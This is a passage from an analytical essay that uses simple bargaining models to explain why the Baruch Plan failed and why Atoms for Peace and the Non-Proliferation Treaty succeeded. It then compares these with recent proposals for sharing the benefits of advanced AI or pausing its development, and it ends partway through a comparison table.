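| Chance that the leader completes the plan | Benefits needed if a halt ends them | Benefits needed if they survive a halt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 10 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 25 |
| 0.2 | 260 | 52 |
| 0.1 | 610 | 61 |
| 0 | No amount is enough | 70 |

Making the benefits last helps most when trust is low and the benefits are large. With B at its original value of 10, making them last lowers the necessary p only from 0.7 to about 0.67. The isotopes and the electricity still years away that were on offer in 1946 would probably not have changed Stalin's mind, whoever controlled the supply.

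Most of those benefits could also have been cut off, since fuel leases would have run out and tracers decay. Scientific knowledge, trained engineers and a production plant in the country would have remained after a cutoff, but they would also have helped most with a bomb, so the Americans had good reason to hold them back. Food, money or the German reparations that the American military governor had just halted would have had less military value and been hard to take back once delivered, but the Baruch Plan did not include them.

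Now suppose the weaker state wants a bomb for the status it brings, so a world in which nobody has one is worth only 50 to it. M + B is then 60, and the state refuses even if p is 1. Making the benefits last does not help, because pM + B can never exceed M + B. The leader could offer larger benefits, but guaranteeing that it will keep its promise is not enough.

An earlier or safer American concession might have changed Stalin's answer if p was too low for him, but not if M + B was too low. He would have refused the Baruch Plan in either case, so his refusal alone does not show whether such a concession could have worked.

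The leader's sincerity does not determine p either. Suppose the leader values completed disarmament at 80 and an arms race at 50, so it signs in good faith. Once the weaker state has stopped its programme, however, the leader could halt the plan and keep its monopoly for longer, which it values at 90. It will then be tempted to halt the plan unless it expects breaking its word to reduce that value by more than 10, through lost allies or public anger at home. The weaker state has to estimate that loss, and its estimate largely determines p.

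### The American side of the problem

The Gromyko proposal would have given the United States the same problem in reverse, because it banned atomic weapons before any inspection began. If an arms race with a head start was worth 70 to the United States, completed control 100, and disarmament without control 0, it too would have needed a 70 per cent chance that the other side would help complete the control system. On these values, both governments would have preferred completed control to an arms race, but each would still have rejected the other's treaty if it saw only a 50 per cent chance of getting there.

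The two positions differed slightly because a ban would have left the United States with Oak Ridge and Hanford, so it would not have lost everything if the ban failed. If the plants and its engineers' experience were worth 30 in that case, the United States would have needed the ban to have about a 0.57 chance of success.

The American advantage was also temporary. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* stated that people generally expected the situation to change profoundly within five to twenty years, and that international control would only speed up the loss of the monopoly. A government that expects to lose an advantage anyway should be more willing to trade it away. Officials who expected the monopoly to last twenty years had much less reason to trade than those who expected five.

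### What inspectors see

If each side could have watched the other closely enough, neither would have needed much trust. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, point out that a state can show it is not arming by letting the other side inspect it. In their model, if inspectors learned only whether a state was arming, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

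Inspectors who check a military base for forbidden weapons also learn how to attack the base. For an agreement to work, inspection must be thorough enough to deter cheating, but it must not reveal so much that the inspecting side would do better to break the agreement and exploit what it has learned. Sometimes even the least inspection that would deter cheating reveals too much, and then no agreement is possible.

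According to Coe and Vaynman, this conflict is worst when the forbidden activity is small, quick or hard to distinguish from civilian work. It is also worse in a closed state, where almost anything an inspector notices may be new information. They compare a ban on producing fissionable material with a ban on turning it into weapons. Production plants are usually large and few, but weapons work could take place at many military bases and be mistaken for tests of ordinary explosives. By this reasoning, the consultants were right to concentrate on materials and plants. But their survey for uranium ore would almost certainly have mapped much else as well.

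Coe and Vaynman draw their evidence from three very different periods. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that guarded him and had hidden the weapons programmes. The United States was trying to have Saddam overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his refusals as a sign that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Unlike Saddam by then, Stalin was hiding a weapons programme, but he too could have had other reasons to keep inspectors out.

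Democracies have also refused inspection. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspection of its land and air forces partly because it would have revealed how small its military stocks were, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". The United States had a similar secret in 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe list as one of the risks to the United States that the Soviet Union might learn how few bombs it had. Coe and Vaynman's main model has only one state that might arm, but they extend it to two in an online appendix and get similar results.

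Their last case shows that negotiators can sometimes ease the conflict. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then decided it could not accept them itself. The 1987 treaty instead allowed access to selected sites, with a sensor at a missile factory that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of the others made there. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, still asks how adversaries can prove compliance without making themselves more vulnerable to espionage.

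Coe and Vaynman have good evidence that officials worried about what inspectors would see, though a government that meant to cheat could have given the same reason for refusing. Their claim that an agreement would always be possible without this worry is harder to apply to 1946. It assumes that thorough enough inspection would catch all cheating, whereas Groves thought an enrichment process would be easy to hide in a large factory. It also assumes that states want weapons only for the advantage they bring in a dispute, and not for status.

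The worked example can include the danger from inspection as a loss that the weaker state would suffer whether or not the leader completed the plan. If that loss is 20, the first condition becomes 100p − 20 ≥ 70, and the weaker state needs a 90 per cent chance of completion instead of 70. If the loss is more than 30, the weaker state refuses even if completion is certain.

### Could a different design have helped?

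One answer is to divide the agreement into smaller steps, so that each side risks less at a time. If a halt after the first step left the weaker state with 65 instead of 0, it could take that step even if the leader had only a one-in-seven chance of completing the plan. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, found some support for this idea. As Powell explains it, Fearon imagined two states dividing territory that also affects their military strength. If each small piece of land changes the odds of victory only slightly, the states never fight. But if one piece, such as a mountain pass, changes the odds sharply, bargaining can break down. Powell found that this change has to be fairly large to cause a breakdown when war destroys a fixed share of what the states are fighting over.

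The atomic bargain would have been easier to divide into small steps at the beginning than at the end. Geologists could have surveyed one province at a time, and the United States could have dismantled one bomb at a time, though in 1946 it had only about ten. The last few steps would have been much larger, because a state that hides five bombs gains little against a rival with a hundred but a great deal against a rival with none. Coe and Vaynman use the same reasoning to argue that a limit of a hundred weapons needs less inspection than a complete ban. Small steps also do not guarantee a fair result. In Fearon's model, the states avoid war because one of them keeps giving way.

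Exchanging concessions simultaneously would have spared both governments from going first. The Soviet Union moved toward this in 1948 by proposing simultaneous treaties, but dismantling bombs is much faster than searching a country. To keep the exchange even, the two sides would have had to agree on a rate, perhaps a few bombs for each region surveyed. As Zaidi and Dafoe note, balancing the stages is harder when the two sides disagree about how strong they are and how much each stage is worth. Soviet negotiators could not have known whether one American bomb was a tenth of the stockpile or a hundredth.

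The consultants' proposal to spread plants among countries would have left the weaker state better off if the plan were halted. Fearon describes a similar practice in older European diplomacy, when a state that gained territory let its rivals make compensating gains so that they had less reason to attack it. In the worked example, if a plant on its territory raised the value of a halt from 0 to 60, the weaker state would need only a 25 per cent chance that the plan would be completed. But the plants would have come too late to help when that state was most exposed, just after the ore survey. Once the Soviet Union had a plant, the Americans would have had more reason to fear that it, rather than the United States, would halt the plan and that it would seize the plant.

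A neutral third party could have helped with inspection by reporting only whether a state was complying and keeping everything else secret. Coe and Vaynman think this could remove the conflict in principle, if both sides trust the third party to be impartial and to keep out spies. Iraq had reason to doubt that the United Nations inspectors met these conditions. In 1946 Soviet officials doubted that any control body would be neutral, and it is hard to think of one that both governments would have trusted.

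No higher authority could have enforced third-party custody of the bombs. The American army could have overpowered a guard on American soil, and if the bombs had been elsewhere, the host country could have taken them. But custody could still have been useful, because it would have made any attempt to recover the bombs slower and more public. In the leader's case above, a halt was worth only 10 more than completion, so even a modest added disadvantage to halting could have changed its decision.

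The most promising combination would probably have been an inspected halt to American production, custody of the existing material, and a survey that advanced region by region. This would have given the Soviet Union better reason to believe that the Americans would carry out their side of the plan. It would have done little to reduce Soviet exposure to inspection, and it would not have addressed any Soviet wish for the bomb as a mark of status.

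### What the example leaves out

The example treats each government as one person with fixed preferences. Truman could promise to disarm, but a later president or Congress would have had to carry it out. Powell mentions that commitment problems can arise because one Congress cannot bind another, as well as because there is no authority above states. The Soviet estimate of p therefore depended on American elections as well as on Truman's intentions.

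This account of the bargaining also includes only two countries. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the British had restarted their own bomb project after Hiroshima, and completed disarmament would have been worth less to Moscow if Britain had stayed outside it. The United States also had to consider its allies, who depended on it for protection against the Soviet army.

The value of 70 assumes that the leader would let the weaker state build its bomb without attacking. Fearon's theory suggests that a declining power might attack instead, and some prominent Americans wanted to. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute American restraint to a war-weary public, weak American forces and the likely cost of a general war. The threat of attack could still have affected the talks. According to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the American programme, the Soviet side argued that negotiations could not be fair while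 the United States could use its monopoly to coerce other countries into accepting its plan.

Finally, the values would have changed during the negotiations. Delayed peaceful benefits were worth less than immediate ones, and a Soviet bomb became more valuable as the programme came closer to finishing one. If the bomb's value rose from 70 to 90, the necessary chance of completion would rise from 0.7 to 0.9, even if the American offer stayed the same.

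## Atoms for Peace and the Non-Proliferation Treaty as later bargains

In the worked example, a state refuses peaceful benefits if it values its own bomb highly enough and doubts that the leader will disarm. The refusal in 1946 doesn't reflect a general rule, because in two later bargains countries accepted a share of the benefits while others kept the power. In 1957 the Soviet Union helped found the International Atomic Energy Agency, which spread peaceful atomic technology while the nuclear powers kept their bombs. After 1968 nearly every country promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty never to build a bomb, although five others kept theirs.

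### Eisenhower's offer

On 8 December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed to the General Assembly that the governments with atomic programmes give some of their uranium and fissionable material to a new international agency. The agency would store the material and find ways to use it in medicine, farming and, above all, generating electricity for countries short of power. The proposal, which became known as Atoms for Peace, did not ban the bomb or require anyone to admit inspectors before it began. Eisenhower presented this as an advantage, because governments could start without first settling the argument over inspection that had defeated the Commission.

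The United States had lost its monopoly by then, but it had more than a thousand bombs, roughly ten times as many as the Soviet Union. Two days after the speech, Eisenhower wrote in his diary that the United States could give up two or three times as much material as the Russians and still improve its relative position. He also wanted the weapon to remain usable. In March 1953, according to the minutes of a National Security Council meeting, he and his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, had agreed that the taboo on using atomic weapons would have to be destroyed.

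In its reply of 21 December, Moscow objected that the plan would move a little material to peaceful use and leave the rest for bombs, and it asked for a promise not to use atomic weapons. In April 1954 it added that giving reactors to more countries would also give them the means to make bombs, an objection Lilienthal's consultants would have recognised.

### What the new agency could do

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which opened in Vienna in 1957, had very little in common with the Authority proposed in 1946. It owned no mines or power stations, and governments could build nuclear facilities without its permission. It was meant to hold a bank of nuclear fuel, but most countries preferred to get their reactors and fuel directly from the United States or another supplier, and the bank remained small.

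The IAEA's inspectors could enter a country only with that country's agreement, usually as a condition of receiving help. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) explains that the IAEA still cannot punish anyone. Inspectors report to a Board of Governors, which can refer a violation to the Security Council, and only the Council can impose sanctions or authorise force. The Board now has 35 seats. It reserves 13 for countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the member states elect the other 22 members for two-year terms.

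No country has a veto on the Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency, so the Soviet Union could be outvoted there, as it had feared in 1946. This mattered much less in 1957 because the Board had little to decide. It could not close a Soviet mine or ration fuel to a Soviet power station, and if it reported the Soviet Union to the Security Council, the Soviet veto still applied.

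### Why Moscow joined

The American government had made clear that it would set up the agency without the Soviet Union if necessary. In September 1954 Moscow agreed to continue the talks, and in July 1955 it offered the agency 50 kilograms of fissionable material. Soviet officials did not want the United States to dominate peaceful atomic energy around the world, and they saw the agency as a place to gain influence. They also had a scientific motive. In July 1954 a commission under Kurchatov reported that Soviet research lagged in some areas of nuclear physics, partly because its scientists had no contact with foreigners.

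During the negotiations the Soviet Union supported India and other developing countries that opposed strict inspections. India objected that inspectors would visit the countries that needed help but not the ones that had bombs. Moscow gave up nothing by backing India, and it gained goodwill.

Soviet membership is a poor test of whether countries accept benefits without power, because the Soviet Union already had hydrogen bombs and a working atomic power station. It also gave up neither secrecy nor weapons by joining.

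India is a better test, and it accepted nuclear assistance without giving up the option of building a bomb. In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply a research reactor and the United States supplied heavy water for it, in return for little more than a promise of peaceful use. India used plutonium made in the reactor for its first nuclear explosion in 1974, which it described as peaceful but which bore out the Soviet warning of 1954.

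### The exchange of 1968

The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in March 1970. Its main terms are these:

- The states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 may keep their weapons, but may not transfer them to anyone or help another country to make them. These states are the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China.
- All other members promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and to let the IAEA inspect their nuclear material.
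- All members have a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and those that can are to help the others obtain it.
- All members promise to negotiate in good faith towards an early end to the arms race and towards nuclear disarmament. There is no deadline.
- A member may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

The idea of treating countries unequally was older than the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Goldschmidt traces it to the peace treaties of February 1947, in which Bulgaria, Finland, Hungary, Italy and Romania had to renounce atomic weapons as defeated states. He adds that some people in France later used their country's advantage over Germany as an argument for a French bomb.

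West Germany was also the main obstacle to an American-Soviet agreement in the 1960s. Washington had been considering a NATO force in which allies, including West Germany, would jointly own nuclear weapons. Timerbaev describes how the two sides resolved this in 1966. That July an American negotiator, Adrian Fisher, privately offered his Soviet counterpart a text that banned transfers to states but did not mention groups of states. The Soviet diplomat called it a step in the right direction but not enough. On 30 August Fisher's superior, William Foster, advised the Secretary of State that no treaty was possible unless it covered groups too. He thought such a treaty could still permit consultation within NATO and the existing "two key" arrangements, under which allies could fire American weapons only with American consent.

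The final treaty banned transfers to any recipient, and the jointly owned force never came into being. West Germany got American protection and a part in NATO's nuclear planning, but not a bomb that it could use on its own.

### Why most states accepted

Few experts in the early 1960s expected so many countries to do without the bomb. Nine countries have it today. Carl Robichaud, who directs grants for work on nuclear risk, recalls in Asterisk's *The puzzle of non proliferation* that President Kennedy warned in 1963 of 15 to 25 nuclear states by the 1970s. Kennedy relied on a secret study that named eight likely candidates: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel.

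Four of the eight built bombs, and none of them had a dependable nuclear ally. Of the other four, Australia, Japan and West Germany had American protection, and Sweden was neutral. An alliance therefore seems to have made a bomb less attractive, though eight countries are a small sample, and Britain and France built bombs inside NATO. Asterisk describes the guarantees as transactional, because an ally had to give up its nuclear ambitions to keep its protection. The Soviet Union imposed the same condition on its allies in Eastern Europe.

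Pressure grew after India's test. Exporting countries agreed on which nuclear goods to sell only under inspection, and in the 1970s the United States made South Korea drop a plan to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium. Later the Security Council imposed sanctions on Iraq, Iran and North Korea, and Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria. Most of this came after 1970, so it helps explain why countries stayed in the treaty more than why the first ones joined. Membership had already risen from 46 to 91 by 1975.

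A bomb was also expensive, but expense alone seldom decided whether a country built one. Pakistan and North Korea managed to pay for one, while West Germany and Japan could easily have afforded one but did not build it. For many governments, the risk of losing an ally or provoking a neighbour mattered more.

Countries also gained if their neighbours kept the same promise. All 33 states of Latin America and the Caribbean eventually joined a separate 1967 treaty that bans nuclear weapons from the region. Argentina and Brazil, which had both run suspicious nuclear programmes, began inspecting each other's sites in the early 1990s and then joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

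The worked example, again with illustrative numbers, can show why this exchange was easier to accept than the Baruch Plan. Suppose a small ally values having a bomb at 25, after subtracting the expense and the protection it would lose. It values peaceful benefits at 10 and its neighbours' restraint at 20. Joining the treaty gives it 30, so it joins even if it thinks the great powers will never disarm. If its main rival stays outside the treaty, joining gives it only 10, and it is better off building the bomb.

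On this account, the peaceful technology was useful but rarely decisive. Countries could get reactors from the United States before the treaty existed, and India got them without signing it. Some of the technology made the problem worse. Matthew Fuhrmann's book *Atomic Assistance*, which Asterisk cites, argues that such civilian nuclear aid caused insecurity.

Timerbaev gives more weight to the promise of disarmament talks. He thinks the other states would have refused to give up the bomb without it. The promise may well have helped governments defend the treaty at home. But most of those governments stayed in the treaty while the two largest arsenals kept growing, and the superpowers still had about 57,000 nuclear weapons between them when the Cold War ended. In 1995 the members made the treaty permanent, after the nuclear powers repeated their promise. Either the members had not expected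 much disarmament, or they valued the rest of the bargain enough to do without it.

### The countries that stayed out, and the one that left

India had lost a border war to China in 1962, and China tested a bomb two years later. Under the treaty's cut-off date, China could join as a nuclear power and India could not. Indian diplomats had asked the great powers for security guarantees and received none they considered reliable. They rightly called the treaty discriminatory. It also discriminated against dozens of countries that signed, but few of those faced a hostile nuclear neighbour without an ally to deter it.

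Pakistan stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty because India did, and repeatedly offered to sign if India would. It began its bomb programme in 1972, just after losing its eastern half, now Bangladesh, in a war with India. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, who started the programme, had said that Pakistanis would "eat grass or leaves" if they had to in order to get a bomb.

Israel had several hostile neighbours and no formal alliance with the United States. It had secretly built a bomb by 1967, so signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty would have meant giving up a weapon it already had or lying to inspectors. In 1969 Israel apparently reached an understanding with President Nixon that the United States would stop pressing it to sign as long as it neither tested a bomb nor announced that it had one.

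North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 at Soviet urging, hoping for Soviet reactors. It lost much of its Soviet support at the end of the Cold War. In 1992 IAEA inspectors found signs that it had extracted more plutonium than it had declared, and in 1993 it announced that it would withdraw from the treaty. It suspended its withdrawal, and in 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. The reactors were years behind schedule in 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium and the agreement collapsed. North Korea declared its withdrawal in January 2003, citing American threats, and tested a bomb in 2006.

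North Korea had probably cheated before the Americans fell behind with the reactors, so the delay does not fully explain the failure. But the United States could withhold the benefits, and they were worth little to a government that feared attack. Ukraine's experience will not have reassured such governments. In 1994 it agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons left on its soil in return for economic help and a promise by Russia and others to respect its borders. Russia invaded in 2014 and again in 2022.

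### Was the Soviet offer of 1947 a forerunner?

Goldschmidt thinks the Soviet proposals of June 1947 closely resembled the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He also thinks the objections that he and his Western colleagues made to the proposals would have defeated the treaty if anyone had applied them to it in 1968. The table compares the proposals and the treaty with the Baruch Plan.

| | Baruch Plan | Soviet proposals of 1947 | Non-Proliferation Treaty |
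|---|---|---|---|
| Who may keep bombs | Nobody, once control is working | Nobody, before inspection begins | Five states |
| Who runs dangerous plants | The Authority | Governments | Governments |
| Which countries must accept inspection | All members | All members | Members without nuclear weapons |
| Uranium mines | Under the Authority's control | Open to inspectors | Exempt from routine inspection |
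| Punishment | Security Council, without a veto | Security Council, with a veto | Security Council, with a veto |

The two schemes do resemble each other on inspection, and both recognised a right to peaceful research. The Soviet one was somewhat stricter, because Western uranium producers later kept inspectors out of their mines to protect commercial secrets.

The 1947 bargain would have required the United States to destroy its bombs and the Soviet Union to open its plants. The Non-Proliferation Treaty required neither. As Goldschmidt recognises, the superpowers used it to impose on almost all other countries the inspections they had not accepted for themselves.

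In 1948 he and his colleagues had called it "completely unrealistic" for countries to give up nuclear weapons without any assurance that all others would be prevented from making them. He finds it ironic that 127 countries had done so by 1986. But hardly any of the 127 had a bomb to destroy, and many had a superpower to protect them. The 1948 judgment was reasonable for the country they had in mind, the United States, which would have been disarming while its rival had a secret programme.

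Their technical criticism also proved correct. They had said that the Soviet scheme could not find hidden plants, and in 1991 the world learned that Iraq, a member of the treaty, had run a secret weapons programme alongside its inspected sites. The IAEA then drew up stricter rules, called the Additional Protocol, which give inspectors more information and wider access. According to Asterisk, 140 states have accepted it. A country can still lawfully enrich uranium and come very close to a bomb, which the consultants of 1946 had wanted to prevent. The treaty has worked despite weak inspection mainly because most of its members have not wanted to cheat.

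Goldschmidt suggests that serious talks might have led to an early version of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, with only two nuclear powers and few enough bombs for them to abolish later. He does not claim that either superpower would have given up the bomb in 1948. Even so, his suggestion seems optimistic, because either Stalin would have had to admit inspectors while he was still building his first bomb, or the Americans would have had to exempt him from inspection and accept a Soviet bomb in advance.

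### Did the superpowers have to be vulnerable first?

Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) offer another explanation of why agreement was possible in 1968 but not in 1946. According to Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), they argue that the treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both saw an interest in stopping the bomb from spreading further. They contrast this with the Baruch Plan, which Moscow saw as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

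In 1946 Soviet forces could not reach American cities, but by the mid-1960s each side could destroy the other's. A treaty that let existing nuclear powers keep their bombs would have made the American monopoly permanent in 1946, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 protected the Soviet arsenal as well.

But that last point depends on the Soviet Union having a bomb, and it could have had one without being able to devastate the United States. It acquired the bomb and the ability to devastate the United States within about fifteen years of each other, so it is hard to tell which mattered. The founding of the IAEA suggests that having the bomb was enough for limited cooperation, because the Soviet Union joined before it had any missiles in service that could reach America. But IAEA membership required much less of the superpowers than the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which they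 had to deny the bomb to their own allies.

China's nuclear test in 1964 also gave Washington and Moscow a common worry, and Moscow had reason to regret the technical help it had given China before the two countries quarrelled. Mutual vulnerability was not enough to produce a treaty. The superpowers could already destroy each other in 1966, when their talks were deadlocked over NATO, and the treaty had to wait until Washington gave up the idea of sharing ownership of nuclear weapons with its allies.

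Mutual vulnerability is therefore a plausible reason why Moscow and Washington could sponsor the same treaty. It does not explain why the other members signed, since almost none of them could threaten either superpower. It also was not enough to bring in every nuclear power, because France and China both had bombs in 1968 and did not join until 1992. The treaty also did not settle how two rivals could give up the bomb together, the problem that had defeated the Baruch Plan.

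### The treaty in 2026

The treaty has 191 members by the usual count, which includes North Korea because the other members have never formally settled its status. India, Pakistan, Israel and South Sudan have never joined. Members meet about every five years to review the treaty, and in 2026 they failed for the third time in a row to agree on a final document.

The conference in New York ended on 22 May. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put the eight-page draft to the members because he saw they would not agree on it. Members disputed several sections, but Viet singled out a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the Americans insisted on criticism of Iran. Iran rejected this and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and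 Israeli attacks on nuclear sites under IAEA safeguards. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, points out that single regional disputes also blocked agreement in 2015 and 2022, and argues that these conferences should not focus on such disputes.

Viet called a third failure disastrous, but the members' legal obligations did not change, and delegates kept expressing general support for the treaty. Six months later, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, still found divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses. The nuclear powers had made little progress on disarmament. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026, three years after Russia had suspended its participation.

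Iran is the most immediate test. After its secret nuclear work was exposed in 2002, it agreed in 2015 to limits and close inspection in return for sanctions relief. The United States withdrew under a new president in 2018, although the IAEA had been reporting that Iran was complying, as Wasil and colleagues note. Iran then gradually stopped keeping its side of the agreement. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and Iran has since kept inspectors out of the bombed facilities.

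On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's Board voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia and China voted against. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) considers Council action unlikely, since both have a veto. Iran's president said the country would accept verification as part of a wider diplomatic agreement. By November, however, members of parliament were debating whether to leave the treaty, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). On 23 November one of them said several withdrawal bills were ready and awaiting a decision by Iran's leaders, as reported in RIA Novosti's *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат* (2026).

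## Offers to share the benefits of advanced AI

Several people have proposed bargains like these for artificial intelligence (AI). A few companies, mostly American and Chinese, build the most capable AI systems. Under some proposals, other countries would receive part of the benefits in return for restraint or political support. Under others, the leaders would share control of the technology or stop developing it. How much power an offer would share depends on who owns the systems, who decides how they are used, who gives up what first, and what each side has if the deal fails.

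A leading AI model is essentially a huge set of numbers, called weights. A company produces the weights by training, in which thousands of specialised chips process text and other data for weeks or months. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model. The chips are expensive and only a few firms can make them, so people who compare AI with atomic energy often treat the chips as the equivalent of fissionable material. Most of the proposals are about superintelligence, AI that is far better than humans at every kind of mental work.

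### Three offers from 2024

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He thought superintelligence might arrive by the end of the decade and give its owner a decisive military advantage, even over countries with nuclear weapons. He wanted the American government to lead the work, together with close allies. They would then offer a wider group of countries, including dictatorships, the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and a promise not to use it against them, if those countries agreed not to build their own. China would get its offer once the United States was clearly going to win.

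That October Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, another leading AI company, made a similar proposal in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would stay ahead by controlling the supply of chips, and would use AI to gain military superiority. It would offer the benefits of AI to more and more countries in return for their support, until its remaining adversaries were better off accepting the offer than competing. Both writers compared their offers to Atoms for Peace.

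Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who had also worked at OpenAI, named his July 2024 proposal "Chips for Peace" after Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" programme. In Hatz's summary, participating states would commit to regulating the most advanced AI at home, sharing its benefits widely, and jointly restricting the supply of chips and other essential inputs to states that stayed out.

In all three schemes, the leading countries and their companies would own the best systems and decide how to use them. O'Keefe's would require the most of the leaders, because they would have to regulate their own companies. But most other countries would have to give up competing before they knew how reliably the benefits would come. If the arrangement collapsed, the leaders would still have their models, chips and military advantage, while the others would have only what they had already received and would be further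 behind than when they joined.

Baruch had at least promised that the United States would eventually give up its atomic bombs. Aschenbrenner and Amodei wanted the democracies to stay ahead in AI, so a country that accepted their terms would have to trust those democracies indefinitely.

Both expected China to accept once it had no hope of catching up, rather than for the benefits alone. In the worked example, the value of China's own programme would then fall from 70 to something much lower. The plan is coherent, but it works only after the leader has pulled far ahead, and until then a rival that has read it has a strong reason to speed up. Bohr warned in 1945 that an offer made too late might look like coercion, and Aschenbrenner's offer to China would have been deliberately late.

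Amodei has since written more about keeping the lead than about sharing the benefits. In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model close to the best American ones, he defended strict controls on chip exports. He argued that a temporary lead might become a lasting one if AI systems helped build better AI systems. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, he still opposed selling chips to China, but he also worried that democratic governments and AI companies might abuse the power AI gave them. That worry weakens the case for his original offer, which depended on their good behaviour. Aschenbrenner founded an investment fund named after his essay. O'Keefe has written about designing AI agents that obey the law.

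In practice, the closest thing to these offers has been the sale of AI systems abroad. In July 2025 President Trump ordered his officials to promote exports of complete American AI systems, from chips to applications, to friendly countries. Customers pay for the systems, and the American government decides who may buy the best chips.

### Plans to stop, or to let others catch up

Other authors have proposed that the United States give up its lead. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the American non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would stop racing to build superintelligence. They think nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe, so the halt would last until somebody did, possibly for decades.

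The treaty would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and would require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the permitted maximum. People could keep using existing AI. The treaty would also ban research that led towards superintelligence or made the limits harder to check.

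Scher and colleagues rely on monitoring rather than an international owner like the Authority. Governments would locate the existing AI chips, gather them in monitored facilities and track new ones as they left the factory. An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would run the agreement. Neither could outvote the other, so the council would avoid the foreign majority that Gromyko objected to.

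The draft would bind both countries to the same limits and includes a plan for building up to them in stages. The United States would give up more because it is ahead, but perhaps not much more. The drafters estimated in November 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the agreement failed, each country would presumably still have the chips on its own territory and could start training again, though the United States would have more of them. Each country would also know more about where the other's chips were. The drafters accept that verification might leak sensitive information.

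Countries other than the United States and China would receive security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses if they joined, and might face sanctions if they refused. The coalition could also disrupt a superintelligence project if necessary. The draft divides power between Washington and Beijing and offers almost all other countries benefits without power, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did in 1968. It anticipates adding other powerful states to the council, which would spread power slightly more widely. It also acknowledges that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

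*AI 2040*, a plan published by AI Futures in July 2026, would spread the technology much more widely. Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors wrote it as a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, and the world reaches superintelligence only in 2040. All AI research becomes public, which lets governments see what everybody is doing and lets dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Countries also deliberately enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction", which presumably means that each could destroy the others' data centres if the deal broke down.

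This comes close to the strategic balance that Lilienthal's consultants wanted. Companies in many countries would own advanced systems and could run them within the agreed limits without the leader's permission. But the consultants would have withheld the design of the bomb until a late stage, whereas here the leading companies give up their secrets first to make the rest possible. If the deal failed, a country that had been behind would therefore hold much more than the Soviet Union would have held after the ore survey.

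The danger is that dozens of companies, all close to superintelligence, might then race. According to Hatz, closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous in a mathematical model by Stafford and colleagues. AI Futures replies, in effect, that the alternative is no safer. It does not expect the winner of a race to have much of a lead or to slow down voluntarily. If one company did win and could control its systems, AI Futures thinks a tiny group of people might end up in charge of the world. Its plan is much better than a race if the deal holds. If the deal collapses late, after everybody has caught up, the result may be worse than a race with a clear leader.

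The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI wants a global treaty led by the United States and China. Its president, Rufo Guerreschi, says ten international organisations and more than 40 advisers support it. His funding appeal, *Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI*, calls for a powerful intergovernmental organisation, and in it he promises to avoid the failures of 1946 by making the treaty more inclusively. Such an organisation could share a lot of power or very little, depending on its voting rules and the order in which members gave up their systems.

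So far the group has worked mainly on persuasion, trying to reach about a dozen people who might influence Trump. In a later appeal, the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI put its total funding at about $70,000. It described Trump as the bottleneck, because Chinese leader Xi Jinping has called for global AI governance since 2023. This is probably too hopeful about China. Stalin also endorsed international control in principle, but he didn't agree to the inspections it needed. The group's name may not help either, since the Soviet Union opposed the original plan.

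The table compares the more detailed proposals. The last column is an inference from their terms.

| Proposal | Who owns the systems | Who decides on their use | Who gives up what first | What each side holds if the deal fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner and Amodei | Leading democracies and their companies | The same countries | Other countries give up competing | The leaders hold everything they had. The others hold what they have received. |
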